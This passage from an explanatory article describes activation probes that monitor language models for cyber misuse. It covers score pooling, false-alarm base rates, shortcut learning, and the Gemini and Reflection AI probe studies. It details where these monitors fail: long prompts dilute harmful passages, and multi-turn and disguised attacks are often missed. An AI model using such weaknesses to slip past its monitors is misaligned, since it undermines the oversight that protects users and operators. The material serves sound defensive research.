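
In a live system, the probe scores each token as soon as the model has processed it, so an alert can come mid-answer. The answer may take slightly longer to stop. In vLLM, at least one more token usually appears after the alert, according to Khatri.

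### Pooling the scores of a long text

A probe gives a 1,000-token text 1,000 scores, which the system has to pool into a single decision. Suppose the threshold is 0. A harmful request contains ten consecutive tokens that score 4, and the rest of its tokens score −1. A harmless text has one stray token that scores 5.

| Pooling method | Harmful request in 20 tokens | Harmful request in 1,000 tokens | Harmless text of 1,000 tokens |
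|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 1.5 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Highest token | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Highest moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest mean of ten neighbouring tokens | 4 | 4 | −0.4 |

The mean misses the request in the longer text because the harmless tokens outnumber those in the request. The highest token score catches the request but also raises a false alarm. The moving average in the third row gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous average, which lowers the stray score but not enough to prevent a false alarm. The ten-token mean classifies all three texts correctly, though it would miss a harmful passage of only one token.

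An attention probe learns to weight each token according to its activation, then averages the token scores using those weights. These weights are separate from those of the model's own attention heads. The weighting helps less as the text gets longer. If each of the ten harmful tokens counts 100 times as much as any other token, they hold half the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1 percent in a text of 900,000.

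### Base rates and false alarms

Most users of a language model are not attempting a cyberattack, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If a share π of conversations is harmful, and the probe flags a share R of the harmful conversations and F of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are correct is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic figures for R and F from a probe built by the company Reflection AI. The probe flagged 94.1 percent of harmful test conversations and 5.44 percent of harmless ones. Since 45 percent of the test conversations were harmful, about 93 percent of the alerts were correct.

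The table applies the same probe to 100,000 conversations, assuming that 100 are harmful and that the probe catches the same share of them as in the test. The second and third rows use the false-positive rates from a separate set of ordinary coding sessions, which the probe flagged much less often than the difficult harmless conversations in the main test. The third row uses a stricter threshold.

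| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.44% | 94 | 5,435 | 1.7% |
| 0.56% | 94 | 559 | 14% |
| 0.09% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

In the second row, catching every harmful conversation would add only 6 correct alerts, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 280 false ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) account for this imbalance by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks have a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which resemble attacks, have a weight of 2.

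Another remedy is to send flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier. If that classifier dismissed 95 percent of the 559 false alarms and kept 90 percent of the 94 correct alerts, 75 percent of the remaining alerts would be correct. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind. The first stage can flag more traffic without blocking many harmless users, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

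### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe may score well because it has learned something that only correlates with the intended property. A flexible probe can also learn the task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the activations. Researchers can test for this with a control task, in which they give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train an identical probe to predict it. If the probe is 95 percent accurate on the real task and 90 percent on the arbitrary one, its accuracy is weak evidence of how the model represents the real property.

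Control tasks don't detect shortcuts in the data, such as a difference in style between harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers check for these by testing the probe on data from other sources. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. The probes were over 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but recognised between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar datasets.

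Wang and colleagues then had a language model make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63 to 92 percent of these prompts as harmful. When the prompts were reworded, the probes classified most of them correctly, so the original phrasing had evidently caused the errors. Training on only two datasets makes such a shortcut likely, because a probe can use any consistent difference between the datasets to separate them.

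A third control is a classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the same kind of classifier as the probe but replaces the activations with counts of words, word pairs or short character sequences. One version uses only the prompt's length. If such a classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the activations added anything.

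The results of this comparison vary. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, word counts alone usually gave more than 95 percent accuracy on prompts from the training datasets. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports 90 percent accuracy for probes that sorted questions by the kind of thinking they require, 73 percent for word counts and 17 percent for chance. Word counts therefore achieved about three quarters of the probes' improvement over chance. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identified which capabilities a query required. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes were 79 percent accurate and the text classifiers were 62 percent accurate.

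A probe may beat word counts only because it draws on the model's understanding of the text, which the model would have whenever it read that text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether activations from the run that produced an answer contain information beyond that understanding. They asked models whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong and hinted at the desired answer. Monitors, which were small trained additions to the model and more flexible than a linear probe, then had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

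One monitor used the original run. Others used runs on a paraphrase, on the same text packed into a single message, or on the same conversation after an extra instruction. Across four models, the original run gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, consistently higher than the best alternative's 0.95 to 0.97, but never by more than 0.014. A simple score based on the probabilities of the two possible answers reached 0.92 to 0.96.

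The monitors could read activations, despite the small gap. In a separate check, Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to the residual stream with a positive or negative sign. The text could not reveal the sign, but monitors learned to identify it. The original run also helped more on anecdotes where paraphrasing changed whether the hint mattered. Oldfield and colleagues do not know what causes the advantage. Other comparisons of probes with text monitors have had mixed results, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that access to a model's internals helps less than researchers hoped when the transcript already settles the answer.

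### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but the test included prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly program code. The table shows how several probe designs performed on these long prompts, and the last column gives their weighted error across all the tests.

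| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Highest token for each of 20 learned scores | 0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
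| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The failures are consistent with how each probe combines token scores. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt missed most long attacks, and probes that used the highest-scoring token produced far too many false alarms. Among the designs trained only on short prompts, the three best had weighted errors of 2.5 to 2.6 percent, too close to rank. One of them came from the evolutionary search system AlphaEvolve. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed design for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

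The windowed probe also missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42 percent of those written to disguise their purpose. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower weighted error than any probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. The margins of error are wide enough that the order could easily change.

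The clearest benefit came from pairing a probe with a language model. The probe passes prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. The pair had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. The research informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, although the experiments covered users' inputs but not the model's answers.

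### Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse

Reflection AI's probe for its model Beam also scores the model's answers. It reads one layer, reduces the 5,120 entries of the residual stream to 64 features, and uses them to update a running summary of 128 numbers at every token, so each score can depend on the whole conversation so far. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with 501 billion in Beam.

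A language model divided the training and test conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled most of them as harmful or harmless. The training set had about a million labelled chunks. Alfano and colleagues then compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model that read each chunk and the conversation before it. They set both systems' thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations.

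| Result on the test set | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding harmful chunks, but it also flagged more harmless ones. Comparing the two across all thresholds with a false-positive rate of up to 10 percent corrects for this difference in false positives. The AUROC over this range, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5, was 0.884 for the probe and 0.781 for Kimi K3. For whole conversations, the two were nearly equal at the 5 percent setting, so the probe's main advantage was in locating the harm.

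The test labels probably give the probe an advantage over Kimi K3, because the probe was trained on a million examples labelled by the same procedure, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. But some of the probe's false positives may be labelling errors. It flagged 21 percent of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8 percent in harmless conversations. When Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, many appeared harmful.

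Kimi K3 did better than the probe on some other data. It flagged 0.03 percent of ordinary coding sessions, compared with 0.56 percent for the probe, although it judged whole sessions instead of every token. It was also slightly better at recognising isolated harmful requests when few false alarms were allowed. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the share that succeeded without triggering an alert from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't measure how well the probe would withstand someone trying to evade it.

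With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on an extra GPU reduced the system's total output by 0.6 percent. Beam was already using four GPUs, so adding a fifth reduced the output per GPU by about 20 percent. When the probe shared one of the original four instead, total output fell by 4.8 percent, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Heatmaps of token scores

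Colouring each token by its probe score produces a picture much like an attention heatmap. Alfano and colleagues show one in which red marks the tokens whose scores exceed the threshold, including parts of a destructive request and of Beam's response. A reviewer can use it to find the passage to check. But the red tokens are not necessarily the evidence for the alert, because the running summary includes earlier tokens and the residual stream at each token contains information from elsewhere in the text.

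The heatmap also depends on how the developer trained the probe. Alfano and colleagues trained probes that differed only in whether each chunk had its own label or the whole conversation had one. By the same measure, one pair scored similarly at detecting harmful conversations (0.947 and 0.958) but differently at locating harmful requests (0.900 and 0.641). Their heatmaps could therefore highlight very different tokens, even though Beam's activations and answers were the same.

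Even the better-trained probe often fired before or after the labelled harm. In 1,586 of 2,828 harmful conversations, its first alert came during the first harmful chunk. The first alert came before that chunk in 279 conversations and after it in 795. The probe gave no alert in the other 168.

The probe also works on text that Beam didn't write. Alfano and colleagues ran conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1 through Beam and scored the resulting activations. A probe trained on Beam's own conversations scored 0.926 on both Beam's conversations and DeepSeek's. Beam's activations can't have caused DeepSeek's answers, so the probe must be able to recognise harmful content without detecting why a model produced it. That is enough for a misuse monitor, which only has to find harmful conversations.

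Testing whether the model used the information the probe detects would require an intervention. In the two-dimensional example, a researcher could remove the part of (4, 1) that lies along w, leaving (1.2, 2.4). This removal would necessarily lower the probe's score from 2.5 to −1, but the researcher would have to run the rest of the model on the altered activation to see whether the model's answer changed.
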